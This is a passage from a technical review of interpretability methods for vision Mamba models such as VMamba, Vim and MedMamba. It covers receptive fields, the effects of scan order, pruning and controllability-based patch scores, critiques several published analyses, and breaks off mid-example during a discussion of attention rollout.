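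Training changed VMamba-T's receptive field from local to global but hardly changed that of DeiT-S. A likely reason is that an untrained attention layer gives all patches roughly equal weights, whereas in an untrained scan a patch's influence already decays along the route. Liu and colleagues believe that this adaptation helps the model perceive images better, but the plots don't test that. In another series of plots, the receptive field of the gated Vanilla-VMamba-T also changes from mostly local to mostly global during training. Some widening is not unusual, since Luo and colleagues observed that the receptive fields of convolutional networks also grow during training.

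An effective receptive field reflects much more of the network than an activation map does. The gradient passes through every layer, including the convolutions, the residual connections and any gates or feed-forward networks. The gradient also includes a pixel's effect on Δ, B and C, which the hidden attention matrix holds fixed. The plots are therefore good evidence that even distant pixels can affect the central output in the trained model.

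The receptive field plots do not identify the evidence for a class. They sum over channels with equal weights, while a class's score uses weights learned for that class. Each plot also starts from one position, whereas the classifier averages over all positions (1,024 for images of this size). Averaging the plots over images removes most of what is specific to any one image. Even for a single image, a gradient describes the effect of small changes and may be a poor guide to the effect of covering a whole patch.

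### Scoring feature maps against object outlines

A feature map assigns each position a number computed from its vector, such as the vector's length or its similarity to the class token. By the later layers, each vector combines information from many patches, so a high value at one position does not show which patches contributed to it.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for such maps in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They tested Vim and Mamba-Reg, a variant of Vim with extra tokens, rather than VMamba. Their maps show how similar each image patch is to the class token or to one of the extra tokens. They took the reference outlines from the validation set of ImageNet-S, which has 12,419 images with detailed object masks.

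The procedure merges all labelled objects in an image into one foreground mask and resizes it to the patch grid. It then applies a series of thresholds to the feature map and records the fractions of foreground and background patches above each one. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) when the foreground fraction is plotted against the background fraction.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch has a higher value than a randomly chosen background patch. Suppose two foreground patches have values of 0.9 and 0.4, and two background patches have values of 0.6 and 0.1. The foreground patch has the higher value in three of the four foreground-background pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random values give 0.5 on average.

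Yang and colleagues then replace the AUC with the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so a map that consistently highlights the background can score as well as one that highlights the object. The replacement raises the scores of early layers, whose AUC was below 50% because background patches tended to have higher values than object patches. The AUC rose with depth.

Networks scored higher after self-supervised training with DINO than after supervised training. In DINO, a student network learns, without class labels, to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Larger models also generally scored higher, although the small model has the clearest maps in the example images in the supplement to *RNN as Linear Transformer*.

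Among the DINO-trained base models, softmax attention had the highest AUC, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. Yang and colleagues found the same order when they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features, with accuracies of 78.2% for softmax attention, 78.1% for Mamba and 74.7% for linear attention.

They explain this order by the ranks of the weight matrices. For blocks of 256×256 entries away from the diagonal, they bound the rank at 256 for softmax attention and 64 for linear attention. Their bound for Mamba is 64 times the rank of the table of decay factors, and they take that rank to be much greater than 1. But they use Mamba-2 layers, where each decay factor between two positions is a ratio of one number for each position. A table of such ratios has rank 1, so Mamba's bound is also 64, in agreement with the theorem in *Transformers are SSMs*. The rank argument therefore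 does not explain the measured differences, though they may be real.

Like the overlap score that Ali and colleagues used, the AUC measures plausibility. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a map that faithfully highlighted the water would not match the outline of the boat.

### Register tokens

Mamba-Reg spaces twelve register tokens evenly through the sequence. These are learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image and are meant to reduce abnormally large vectors at patch positions. Yang and colleagues drew a separate feature map for each register. Registers near the middle tended to have clearer maps, and the classifiers trained on them were more accurate. AUC and accuracy both followed a wave-like pattern along the sequence.

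In the examples, some registers near the start responded to patterns across the image, including distant objects, while later ones responded to particular regions. Yang and colleagues compare this division to the heads of an attention layer. The comparison is loose, because each attention head has its own table of weights, whereas registers are extra positions in the same scans. The differences between their maps show that the network stores different information at each register, but not how that information got there. VMamba has no registers or class token, so it has no direct equivalent of these maps.

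### Similarity between VMamba and MambaOut

The most detailed study of VMamba's feature maps is by Yu and Park, who compared VMamba-T with MambaOut-T. MambaOut has the same kind of four-stage layout but uses a gated block with a 7×7 convolution in place of the scan. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, 81.3% for VMamba-T and 81.5% for MambaOut-T.

Yu and Park first measured how similar the representations were with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain the features of one block, with one row per image, and Y those of another block for the same images. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ then show how similar each pair of images is within each block. After centring these tables to get K and L,

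CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) tr(LL))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A value of 1 means that both blocks arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and uniform scaling, and 0 means no similarity. Yu and Park averaged ten runs with 2,560 images each.

The early stages of VMamba and MambaOut were similar. VMamba's last stage differed from MambaOut and from VMamba's earlier blocks, while MambaOut's representations stayed similar throughout. VMamba's last stage also changed more when Yu and Park fine-tuned the networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. CKA does not show where in an image these differences occur, so Yu and Park examined the individual vectors of the last block.

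### Vector length and direction in VMamba's last block

A vector has a length and a direction, and both affect its contribution to the classification. When VMamba decides between two classes, the contribution of position i is proportional to

(w_a − w_b)·z_i = |w_a − w_b| |z_i| cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between z_i and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If that difference has length 1, a background vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.01 contributes 0.1. An object vector of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 contributes 1. This is how the long background vectors that Yu and Park found in VMamba can have little effect on the decision.

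To test whether longer vectors contain more class information, Yu and Park passed the longest 5%, 10% or 20% of each image's vectors through the classifier one at a time. On a 7×7 grid, these are 3, 5 or 10 of the 49 vectors. MambaOut's average accuracy was highest for the longest 5% and fell as they added shorter vectors. VMamba's average accuracy rose as they did so, which means its longest vectors were not its most informative.

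Yu and Park then scaled every vector to length 1 and classified each one separately. The average accuracy was 52.5% for VMamba and 31.5% for MambaOut, and VMamba's best single vector reached 71.2%. They conclude that VMamba encodes class information mainly in the direction of its vectors, while MambaOut relies more on length.

The gap between the networks in the classification test may partly reflect their classifiers rather than the information in the vectors. In a linear classifier, rescaling a vector z multiplies w_c·z by the same factor for every class, which leaves the order of these products unchanged. The predicted class can change only because the constants b_c are not rescaled.

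A similar test on segmentation avoids this problem, because the decoder that labels the pixels is not a single linear layer. Yu and Park gave all vectors entering the decoder the same length and left the trained weights unchanged. They measured mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and correct regions averaged over classes. VMamba's score fell from 47.9% to 47.5%, while MambaOut's fell from 47.1% to 41.5%. At least for this task, VMamba's vectors remain useful when they all have the same length.

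Yu and Park also mapped which positions supported the predicted class by replacing one vector at a time with the average of all vectors in the image and measuring how much the class score fell. The supporting positions covered broad areas of the object in VMamba but were fewer in MambaOut. The pattern was the same for 224-pixel and 768-pixel images.

For VMamba's readout, leaving normalisation aside, the fall in the score at a 224-pixel resolution is

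e_i = w_c·(z_i − z̄) / 49

where z̄ is the average vector. These values always sum to zero over the image. If every position supported the class, those that supported it less than average would still get negative values. The map therefore compares positions with one another, and a dark area is not necessarily evidence against the class.

This test measures an effect on the output, but only from the last block onwards, so it does not show where in the image a vector's information came from. Yu and Park examined this by using CKA again, this time to compare the final vectors at each position with the initial patch vectors at every position. In the networks trained for classification, the final vectors corresponded only weakly to their own locations. After fine-tuning for segmentation, VMamba's correspondence became much clearer, while MambaOut's changed little. A bright square over the dog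 in a feature map from the classification model may therefore depend on pixels well outside that square.

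## How patch order shapes VMamba's maps

The bright cross in VMamba's effective receptive field also appears in many of its block maps. The scan routes alone would produce a cross, even for a blank image, so the cross doesn't necessarily mean that a patch's own row and column contain the most useful information. It helps to work out what pattern the routes would produce before attributing any part of a map to the image's content.

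### Distance along the scan routes

If every patch multiplies the earlier state by 0.95 and all other factors in the weight equal 1, an input that entered the state k steps earlier has a weight of 0.95^k. The value 0.95 is illustrative, but VMamba's first block would have a constant decay for a blank image, except near the border, because the model has no position embeddings and so gives identical patches identical step sizes.

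On a 56×56 grid, a patch *a* rows and *b* columns from the chosen one is |56*a* + *b*| steps away along the rows and |56*b* + *a*| steps away along the columns. The sum over the four routes contains one weight for each distance.

| Position relative to the chosen patch | Steps along rows | Steps along columns | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour | 1 | 56 | 1.01 |
| Ten columns to the left | 10 | 560 | 0.60 |
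| Upper-right neighbour | 55 | 55 | 0.12 |
| Upper-left neighbour | 57 | 57 | 0.11 |
| Ten rows up, ten columns left | 570 | 570 | below 10⁻¹² |

The left neighbour has a weight of 0.95 on the row-by-row route. The upper-left neighbour touches the chosen patch at a corner, but it is 57 steps back on both forward routes and has a weight of 0.05 on each. A patch ten columns away in the same row has more than five times the upper-left neighbour's combined weight. These weights form a cross when plotted as a map.

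The row-by-row route also creates bright areas on the opposite side of the image from a patch, because it jumps back to the left edge at the end of each row. For a patch in column 4, the last patch of the row above is only four steps back and keeps a weight of 0.81. In video models, the routes also run through time, which adds a bias between frames.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *2DMamba*, call this mismatch between image distance and route distance "spatial discrepancy". Their alternative scans each row from left to right and then runs down each column over the results. With a constant decay, the exponent becomes the number of rows plus the number of columns between two patches. For the last patch of a 3×3 grid, the exponents are:

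| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, one-dimensional scan | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Middle row, one-dimensional scan | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bottom row, one-dimensional scan | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Top row, two-dimensional scan | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle row, two-dimensional scan | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom row, two-dimensional scan | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the 56×56 grid, the upper-left neighbour would be two steps away instead of 57, and its weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.90. When the decay varies with the input, information travels along the supplying patch's row and then down the receiving patch's column, and only the patches on this L-shaped path can weaken it.

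Zhang and colleagues retrained VMamba-T with their scan. The cross disappeared from the model's effective receptive field, which is good evidence that the one-dimensional routes cause the cross. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 82.8%, so the cross does not seem to make much difference to classification. Semantic segmentation improved more, from 47.9% to 48.6% mean intersection over union.

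### Decay in trained networks

A decay factor of 0.95 may be too high for a typical channel. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* reports average factors of about 0.2 in shallow layers and 0.6 to 0.8 in deeper ones. These figures come from a linear-attention model with an added forget gate, so VMamba's may differ. At 0.2, a patch three steps back keeps less than 1% of its weight.

An average decay can understate the weight that remains over long distances. For example, two channels with decays of 0.99 and 0.21 per step have an average decay of 0.6, and 0.6^57 is practically zero. But the slower channel still has a weight of 0.56 after 57 steps, so the average weight of the two channels is 0.28. The distant parts of a channel-averaged map therefore come mostly from the channels that decay most slowly.

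Shi, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Multi-Scale VMamba*, measured decay in the last block of VMamba-T. They plotted the decay between the central patch and every other position, averaged over 50 ImageNet images and all channels. In more than 40% of the map, the decay factors for the horizontal and vertical routes differed by more than a factor of ten. They conclude that one route often dominates and that the others are partly redundant.

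The maps were made from larger images than usual to show finer detail, which also made the routes longer. On the normal 7×7 grid, the lengths of the two routes from the centre differ by at most 18 steps. With a decay factor of 0.95 per step, a tenfold ratio between their contributions requires a difference of 45 steps. One route could therefore dominate much less of the map at the standard resolution, depending on how fast the state actually decays.

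### The Visa study of blocks and patches

*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models*, a 2025 study from Visa Research, looked for spatial patterns in all of VMamba's blocks. The researchers trained a model with 2, 2, 8 and 2 blocks in its four stages on ImageNet for 400 epochs. This layout matches the final VMamba-T, whereas the original version by Liu and colleagues had nine blocks in the third stage. For each of 1,000 test images, the researchers extracted one matrix per block, with the four routes already combined.

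To compare the resulting 14,000 matrices, the researchers used dimensionality reduction, which shows each matrix as a point on a scatterplot so that similar matrices tend to lie close together. Their tool offers three common methods: PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

One scatterplot compares the blocks within a stage. Each point represents a whole matrix, so the first stage has 2,000 points and the third has 8,000. In all four stages, points from different blocks form separate clusters.

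Another scatterplot compares the patches within a block. The researchers averaged the block's matrices over all 1,000 images and plotted each row of the average, which is the block map of one patch, as a point. In the first stage, the maps changed gradually across the rows and columns of the patch grid. In the second stage, patches from the same grid row or column formed clear clusters. These clusters were weaker in some blocks of the third stage and had mostly faded by the last stage.

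Clicking on a patch displays its map. In the second block of the third stage, the selected patch drew strongly on itself and its row and column. In the fourth and sixth blocks of that stage, it drew weakly on these and more strongly on the rest of the image. The Visa study calls such patterns complementary and suggests that they let VMamba focus on relevant patches.

### Signs, scale and averaging

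Some of these findings follow from the recurrence. When a channel's state is a single number, its maps for two consecutive patches on a route are scaled copies of each other, except at the newest patch. So patches close together on a route should have similar maps whatever the image shows.

Other findings do not fit a constant decay. In the first block, the selected patch drew strongly on patches both below and to the right of it, but the study reports no matching area above and to the left. With a constant decay and equal coefficients on all routes, the map would look the same if rotated 180 degrees around the selected patch. The asymmetry suggests that the trained routes have different coefficients.

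The blocks that give low weights to a patch's own row and column are also unexpected, because a constant decay with positive weights always gives higher weights to that row and column. Negative weights could explain this. The tool colours weights from light for the smallest to dark for the largest, but it is unclear whether it keeps their signs. If it does, −0.95 for a row neighbour would look paler than −0.05 for a diagonal one. Two blocks whose maps look complementary could then weight the same patches equally strongly, but with opposite signs.

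The differences between blocks could also partly reflect scale, because the published procedure includes no normalisation before the comparison. A block whose weights are all twice as large as another's could form its own cluster even if both had the same spatial pattern.

The researchers interpret the fading clusters as a sign that later stages depend more on image content. The averaged matrices are poor evidence for this because averaging removes most of what is specific to each image. They describe the averaging as a way to find "content-agnostic" patterns.

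There are also simpler explanations. The last stage has only 49 patches, so each row or column contributes just seven points to the scatterplot. The routes also favour rows and columns less on a smaller grid. The next table shows this for a constant decay of 0.95, with the weights from all routes added together.

| Grid | Steps to the upper-left neighbour | Weight of the left neighbour | Weight of the upper-left neighbour | Ratio |
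|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 57 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 28×28 | 29 | 1.19 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| 14×14 | 15 | 1.44 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| 7×7 | 8 | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.2 |

In this example, the preference for the row almost disappears by the last stage without any change in how the network responds to content. But with a decay of 0.7, the ratio on the 7×7 grid would still be 6.8, so how much of the fading comes from the grid depends on VMamba's actual decay rates.

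A better test of content dependence would measure how much one block's matrix varies from image to image. In the scatterplots of whole matrices, the two blocks formed separate clusters even in the last stage, which suggests that the matrices varied more between blocks than between images.

### Retraining with other patch orders

To test whether the patch order causes the row and column patterns, the Visa researchers trained three more versions of VMamba from scratch. One reads the patches along diagonals, and another reads them in a spiral. The third uses Morton order, which finishes each 2×2 square of patches before starting the next, each 4×4 square before starting the next, and so on.

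The patterns changed with the patch order. In the diagonal version, patches that were adjacent along a diagonal had similar maps. In the Morton version, the clusters corresponded to compact squares. The researchers looked most closely at the first block of the second stage (stage 1 in the paper, which counts from zero). In every version, patches in this block drew strongly on the patches before them, but the order determined where those earlier patches were in the image.

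This is the study's most convincing result, because changing the supposed cause, patch order, changed the maps as predicted. However, the paper does not explain how it derived four routes from each new order, and it illustrates the similarity between versions with selected examples instead of measuring it.

All three versions reached at least 82.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the figure Liu and colleagues report for VMamba-T. A cross in the maps shows how information travels through the block, but the model can classify photographs equally well with very different patterns.

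Patch order can matter more for other tasks. *Flatten Wisely* (Hardan, Elshenhabi and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 scan strategies in a network of VMamba blocks that outlines tumours and stroke lesions in brain scans. Some strategies used the same order for all four scans, while others combined two or four orders. The number of parameters and the training procedure were the same for every strategy.

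Hardan and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions with the Dice score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The best and worst scan orders differed by 0.11 and 0.12 on two tumour datasets and by 0.27 on a stroke dataset, where scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.820. Simple row and column orders generally did better than diagonal ones. The test sets contained only 16 to 55 patients, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the effect of scan order across the three datasets was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

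The results probably differ from those on ImageNet partly because segmentation has to label each location, while VMamba's classifier averages over all of them. The brain-scan networks also had far fewer patients to learn from. The 3×3 convolution, which mixes neighbouring patches regardless of the scan order, cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of network have it.

*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also reports a different result, from a similar classification experiment on ARM, another vision Mamba with four scan directions. On both ImageNet and satellite images, ARM did worse with any order other than row by row or column by column. Kutscher and colleagues rearranged the patches without adapting ARM's scan directions, and they suggest that this mismatch caused the drop in accuracy. The Visa researchers changed the scans themselves,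 which may be why accuracy held up.

### Removing positions before the scan

The Visa researchers did not remove any patches to check whether those with large weights affected the output. *QuarterMap* (Chi, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) did remove positions, but to make VMamba faster. It keeps every second position in each direction before the scan, which leaves a quarter of the grid. After the scan, it fills each gap by copying the result from a neighbouring position. It does not retrain the network.

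Chi and colleagues applied the method to every third or every second block, leaving out the first stage. ImageNet accuracy changed as follows.

| Model | Original | Every third block pruned | Every second block pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 82.60% | 81.50% | 80.01% |
| VMamba-S | 83.64% | 82.42% | 81.56% |
| VMamba-B | 83.88% | 83.02% | 82.58% |

A loss of about one percentage point suggests that much of the computation in the pruned scans is redundant. Pruning also changes the weights between the remaining positions. A patch ten columns away is now five steps away, so with a decay of 0.95 its weight rises from 0.60 to 0.77. Because the loss is so small, classification may not depend much on the exact weights in these blocks.

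The residual connection still carries every position's original vector past the scan, so the result does not show that VMamba can do without three quarters of the image. The 3×3 convolution before the scan has also mixed neighbouring positions, and every dropped position touches at least one that remains. Performance falls more on tasks that need more spatial detail. In semantic segmentation, mean intersection over union fell by 1.75 percentage points for the base model and by 2.94 for the tiny model.

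Chi and colleagues also pruned all blocks of one stage at a time in VMamba-B. Accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points when they pruned the two blocks of the first stage, 0.9 for the two of the second, 3.4 for the fifteen of the third and 0.1 for the two of the last. The early scans evidently depend more on spatial detail. After the last stage, the classifier averages over all positions, so copying a scan result to its neighbours may do little harm there. The method also removes less in that stage, since it keeps 16 of the 49 positions.

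The paper attributes VMamba's tolerance to the redundancy of its four routes. The base version of Vim, which has two routes, fell from 80.4% to 71.0%, which is consistent with this explanation. But PlainMamba, which also has four routes, fell from 81.6% to 79.3% in one size and from 77.7% to 73.3% in a smaller one, and DeiT-B, a transformer with no scan routes, lost only 2.3 points. The number of routes is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vim also differs from VMamba in its convolution, grid and readout.

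Chi and colleagues compared attention maps from the twelfth block before and after pruning and found them "largely unchanged". They judged this by eye and reported no measure of similarity. Because the scan routes determine much of a map's shape, two maps can look alike even when the scan has processed different information.

QuarterMap also selects positions by their place on the grid, regardless of their weights. Its accuracy figures therefore do not show whether patches with large weights matter more than others. Testing this would require removing the most heavily weighted patches and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number at random.

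## Measuring each patch's influence on the hidden state

A block map starts from one chosen patch, but VMamba's classifier averages over all positions, so no patch is the obvious starting point. *X-VMAMBA* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) avoids the choice by giving each patch a single score for its influence on everything that follows it in the scan. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system.

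### Controllability and observability

A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move its internal state from any starting point to any target. In a selective scan, the inputs are the patches and the internal state is the hidden state h. The counterpart of controllability is observability, which means that the state can be determined from the outputs. An input can change the state a lot without affecting the output, if the change is in a direction that the output does not depend on.

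Mabrok and Zafari first scored each patch by how strongly it moves the final state of the scan. Each later patch multiplies the contributions of earlier ones by another decay factor, so only patches near the end of a route scored high, and the heatmaps were bright mainly in the corners of the image. They recognised this as an artefact of the score. They also pointed out that the classifier uses an average of the outputs at all positions, not the final state.

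### The Jacobian score

Their second score uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. For patch k it adds up the sizes of the derivatives of that patch's own output and of all later ones:

S(k) = Σ_(j≥k) |∂y_j/∂x_k|

∂y_k/∂x_k = C_k B̄_k

∂y_j/∂x_k = C_j (Ā_(k+1) · … · Ā_(j−1)) B̄_k, for j > k

In a single channel, this is almost the sum of the absolute values in column k of the hidden attention matrix. But the product stops at Ā_(j−1), whereas Mamba also applies Ā_j before computing y_j. The factor is missing because the published derivation mixes two ways of numbering the states. With a constant decay factor a, this mistake inflates a patch's influence on later outputs by a factor of 1/a, which is an increase of about 5% when a = 0.95 and a fivefold inflation when a = 0.2.

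The published algorithm computes the score with one backward pass along each of the four routes, in time proportional to the number of patches, and averages the results. It differs slightly from the formula because it adds up a patch's effects on later outputs with their signs and takes the size only at the end. If a patch raises one later output by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5, these effects contribute 1 to the score in the formula and 0 in the algorithm. The algorithm is arguably better suited to a classifier that averages over positions, because opposite changes also cancel in that average.

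Mabrok and Zafari changed this again when they applied the score to language models in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025). Their version takes absolute values of all coefficients first, so nothing cancels. Like Liu and colleagues' matrix, it leaves out the factor Δ_k.

### What the fixed coefficients leave out

The derivation holds Ā, B̄ and C at the values computed for the image, which leaves out how changing a patch would change Δ, B and C. The score therefore reflects only the hidden attention weights, not the total effect of changing a patch.

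*Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) derives one of the missing terms. If the network computes C_t from the input through a weight matrix W_C, the derivative of y_t with respect to an input in the same patch gains the term

Σ_n h_(t,n) (W_C)_n

where n runs over the entries of the state. The size of this term depends on what earlier patches have left in the state. Suppose the state is a single number, 5, and a change in the patch raises C by 0.1. The output rises by 0.5 even if the patch writes nothing into the state and its Jacobian score is zero.

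Like a map of weights, the Jacobian score also ignores the size of the patch's own input.

### The Gramian score

The third score starts from the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how easily inputs can push the state in each direction. For a system with constant coefficients it is

W = Σ_t A^t B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)^t, for t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here A is the matrix that multiplies the state at each step. If A is diagonal, with decay factors a_i, the i-th diagonal entry of W is B_i² / (1 − a_i²). Mabrok and Zafari weight each of these entries by the squared readout and add them up:

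G(k) = Σ_i C_i² B_i² / (1 − a_i²)

They then average over the channels. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. All coefficients in the formula come from patch k itself.

Mabrok and Zafari present the diagonal matrix as the main restriction of this method, but Mamba and VMamba already meet it because their state entries evolve separately. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the same decay at every future step, whereas in a selective scan each later patch sets its own decay. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, a method for shrinking the state of Mamba-2 language models, note that input-dependent coefficients rule out the standard algebraic solution, so they estimate controllability from the states that occur when the model processes real text. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) also estimates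 its Gramians from data, using 4,096 tokens.

The earlier three-patch example, in which a larger Δ_2 means that patch 2 erases more of patch 1, shows the consequence.

| Score of patch 1 | Δ_2 = 0.1 | Δ_2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column sum of the hidden attention matrix | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| Jacobian score as published | 2.90 | 2.14 |
| Gramian score | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The column sum falls by almost half when patch 2 erases patch 1. The published Jacobian score falls by only about a quarter because it omits the decay factor. The Gramian score does not change because it uses nothing from patch 2.

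### Moving the state and moving the output

Both scores include the readout C, so they measure more than changes in the state, but they handle C differently. For example, suppose a channel's state has two entries that both halve at every step, and its readout is fixed at C = (1, 1), so the output is the sum of the two entries.

| | Patch P | Patch Q |
|---|---|---|
| Written into the state per unit of input | (2, −2) | (1, 0) |
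| Distance the state moves | 2.83 | 1 |
| Change in the current output | 0 | 1 |
| Current-output term with absolute values, as in the language-model version | 4 | 1 |
| Gramian score | 10.67 | 1.33 |

Patch P moves the state almost three times as far as patch Q but has no effect on the output, now or later, because its two contributions always cancel. The Jacobian score for P is correctly zero. The Gramian score squares each entry before adding, so P's score is eight times Q's. The absolute values in the language-model version cause the same kind of error.

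In the final VMamba, each state has only one entry, so this cancellation cannot happen within a channel. It can still happen between scan routes, but the algorithm does not capture it because it measures the size of each effect before averaging across routes.

A score can correctly measure a patch's influence on the scan's output without showing how much the patch affects the classification. A gate or a later layer may cancel a change in that output, and any change that remains may shift every class's score equally. The size of a change is a particularly weak guide in VMamba, where Yu and Park found that class information lies mainly in the direction of the vectors.

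Mabrok and Zafari justify the Jacobian score on the grounds that the classifier averages a scan's outputs, but this happens only at the end of the network. The outputs of earlier scans go into further blocks instead. Mabrok and Zafari acknowledge that their analysis treats each layer separately and does not capture activation functions, normalisation, gates or residual connections. These limits are hard to reconcile with their claim that the method is "faithful by construction", meaning that a high score necessarily implies a high influence on the output.

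### Experiments on medical images

Mabrok and Zafari evaluated only the Jacobian score. They say the Gramian score is faster but give no timings.

Mabrok and Zafari used MedMamba (Yue and Li, 2024), a medical image classifier, rather than VMamba itself. MedMamba has VMamba's four scan routes, four stages and averaged readout, with a gate after the scan. Each block sends half of its channels through the scan and the other half through ordinary convolutions, so a map of scan influence covers only half of what the block processes. Mabrok and Zafari do not state which of MedMamba's three sizes they used.

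They trained it on three image sets:

- CMMD, a Chinese database of 5,202 mammograms from 1,775 patients
- DermaMNIST, with 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes
- BloodMNIST, with 17,092 microscope images of blood cells in eight classes

The published heatmaps show example images at the first three layers. In the first layer, influence was spread widely over the image. By the third, it was concentrated around the border of the skin lesion, near the abnormality in the mammogram and on particular blood cells. Other plots show the distribution of scores by layer. Most patches had similar scores in the early layers, while in deeper layers fewer patches had high scores and the highest scores were larger. Mabrok and Zafari describe these trends from the plots but do not quantify them.

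Some of this pattern could arise without any growing focus on the disease. If the three layers belong to the first three stages, the number of positions falls from 3,136 to 196 for a 224-pixel image, so there would be fewer high-scoring patches even if their share stayed the same. The higher peaks may reflect larger coefficients in deeper layers. In the language models that Mabrok and Zafari tested, the mean score in the last third of the layers was 6 to 11 times that in the first third.

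The score also favours the middle of the image. A patch in the upper left corner comes last on two of the four routes, so it has no later outputs to influence there. On a 14×14 grid with a constant decay of 0.95 and all other factors equal to 1, a patch in the middle scores nearly twice as high as the corner patch, even for a blank image. A lesion in the middle of a photograph would therefore tend to look influential regardless of what the network had learned.

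Mabrok and Zafari also plotted the scores separately for different scanning schemes. The distributions varied considerably between schemes, but the shift from diffuse to concentrated influence appeared in all of them. Mabrok and Zafari give no numbers for this comparison either, and unlike the Visa researchers, they do not describe retraining the model with new patch orders. Differences between routes are expected because different patches come last on each.

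### Evidence for diagnostic relevance

Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the network has learned clinically meaningful patterns, but their only evidence is their own inspection of the heatmaps. They did not run masking tests, measure the heatmaps' overlap with lesion outlines, or compare them with heatmaps from an untrained model.

Inspecting the maps can mislead, as the blood cell images show. According to *MedMNIST v2* (2021), which describes the dataset, BloodMNIST contains only individual normal cells from people without infection or blood disease. The maps therefore cannot be highlighting differences between diseased and healthy cells, although Mabrok and Zafari write that the model needs to attend to abnormal cells and suppress redundant information from normal ones.

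The skin images pose a similar difficulty. Mabrok and Zafari interpret high scores at the edge of a lesion as attention to irregular borders, a sign of melanoma. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) finds that DermaMNIST's standard resolution of 28×28 pixels does not capture enough of a lesion's structure. Larger versions exist, but Mabrok and Zafari do not say which they used.

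A direct test is possible for the mammograms because TOMPEI-CMMD, an enhanced version of CMMD described in *Transformer-based Deep Learning Models with Shape Guidance for Predicting Breast Cancer*, includes lesion outlines for 2,601 images. However, overlap between a map and these outlines would not be enough on its own. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of heatmaps from medical vision-language models, compares overlap with the true region against overlap with shifted and random regions. It also hides one small square of the image at a time to see whether the highlighted squares affect the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

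Parveen and Zia (2026, *Certified, Not Explained*) applied several such checks to a related model that assesses lung nodules on CT scans. The model has one block with a forward and a backward scan, and a learned gate that can set a patch's step size to zero. Such a patch writes nothing into the state, so its Jacobian score would be zero. When Parveen and Zia replaced these patches with random noise, the model's malignancy score, before conversion to a probability, changed by up to 5.02. The noise had reached neighbouring patches through the convolution that precedes the state-space scan. When they also blocked that path, the change was exactly zero. The noise was far stronger than anything in a real CT scan, so 5.02 is not a typical effect. The experiment still shows that a score built from the state-space scan's coefficients can miss a patch that affects the output.

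They also measured how much of each gate map fell inside the nodule. On images centred on the nodule, the gate maps placed 20% of their total intensity there, while a fixed map that highlighted the centre placed 33%. After a shift of 16 pixels, the gate maps placed 22% inside the nodule and the fixed map placed 3%. The shift test showed that the gate maps followed the nodule, which the centred images alone could not have shown.

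The maps followed the nodule, but that did not mean they reflected the diagnosis. When Parveen and Zia retrained the model with shuffled diagnostic labels, its predictions fell to chance. Its maps were still as similar to the originals as the maps of two properly trained models were to each other. The training had also included nodule outlines, which Parveen and Zia did not shuffle, so the model could learn where a nodule was without learning to tell whether it was malignant.

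## Turning block matrices into heatmaps for a classification

A hidden attention matrix describes one block, but a classification depends on every block. Ali and colleagues therefore combined the matrices of all 24 blocks of Vim-S, the small version of Vim, into a single heatmap per image. Vim suits this because it classifies from a class token. That token's row in each matrix contains its weights for every patch, so there is no need to choose a starting patch.

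They built three kinds of heatmap, all using a matrix A_λ for each block λ. A_λ is the sum of the matrices for the two scan directions, averaged over channels.

### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest heatmap, raw attention, is the average of the class token's row over the blocks:

r = (1/24) Σ_λ A_λ[class, ·]

The 196 patch weights in r, arranged on the 14×14 grid and enlarged to the size of the image, form the heatmap. It includes only direct transfers from a patch position to the class token. By the middle of the network, the vector at a patch position also contains information from other patches, but raw attention attributes all of it to that position.

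Rollout tries to trace this information back to where it came from. Abnar and Zuidema introduced the method for transformers in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). In Ali and colleagues' version, the heatmap is the class token's row of

R = (I + A_24) · … · (I + A_2) · (I + A_1)

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this product multiplies the weights along each path through the network and then adds up the results. A path can use or skip each block, so there are 2²⁴ (almost 17 million) combinations of blocks.

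A network with two blocks and three tokens is enough to show the difference from raw attention. In block 1, patch 1 draws on patch 2 with a weight of 0.9, and the class token draws on each patch with a weight of 0.2. In block 2, the class token draws on patch 1 with a weight of 0.6 and on patch 2 with a weight of 0.1. All other weights are zero. Adding the identity gives:

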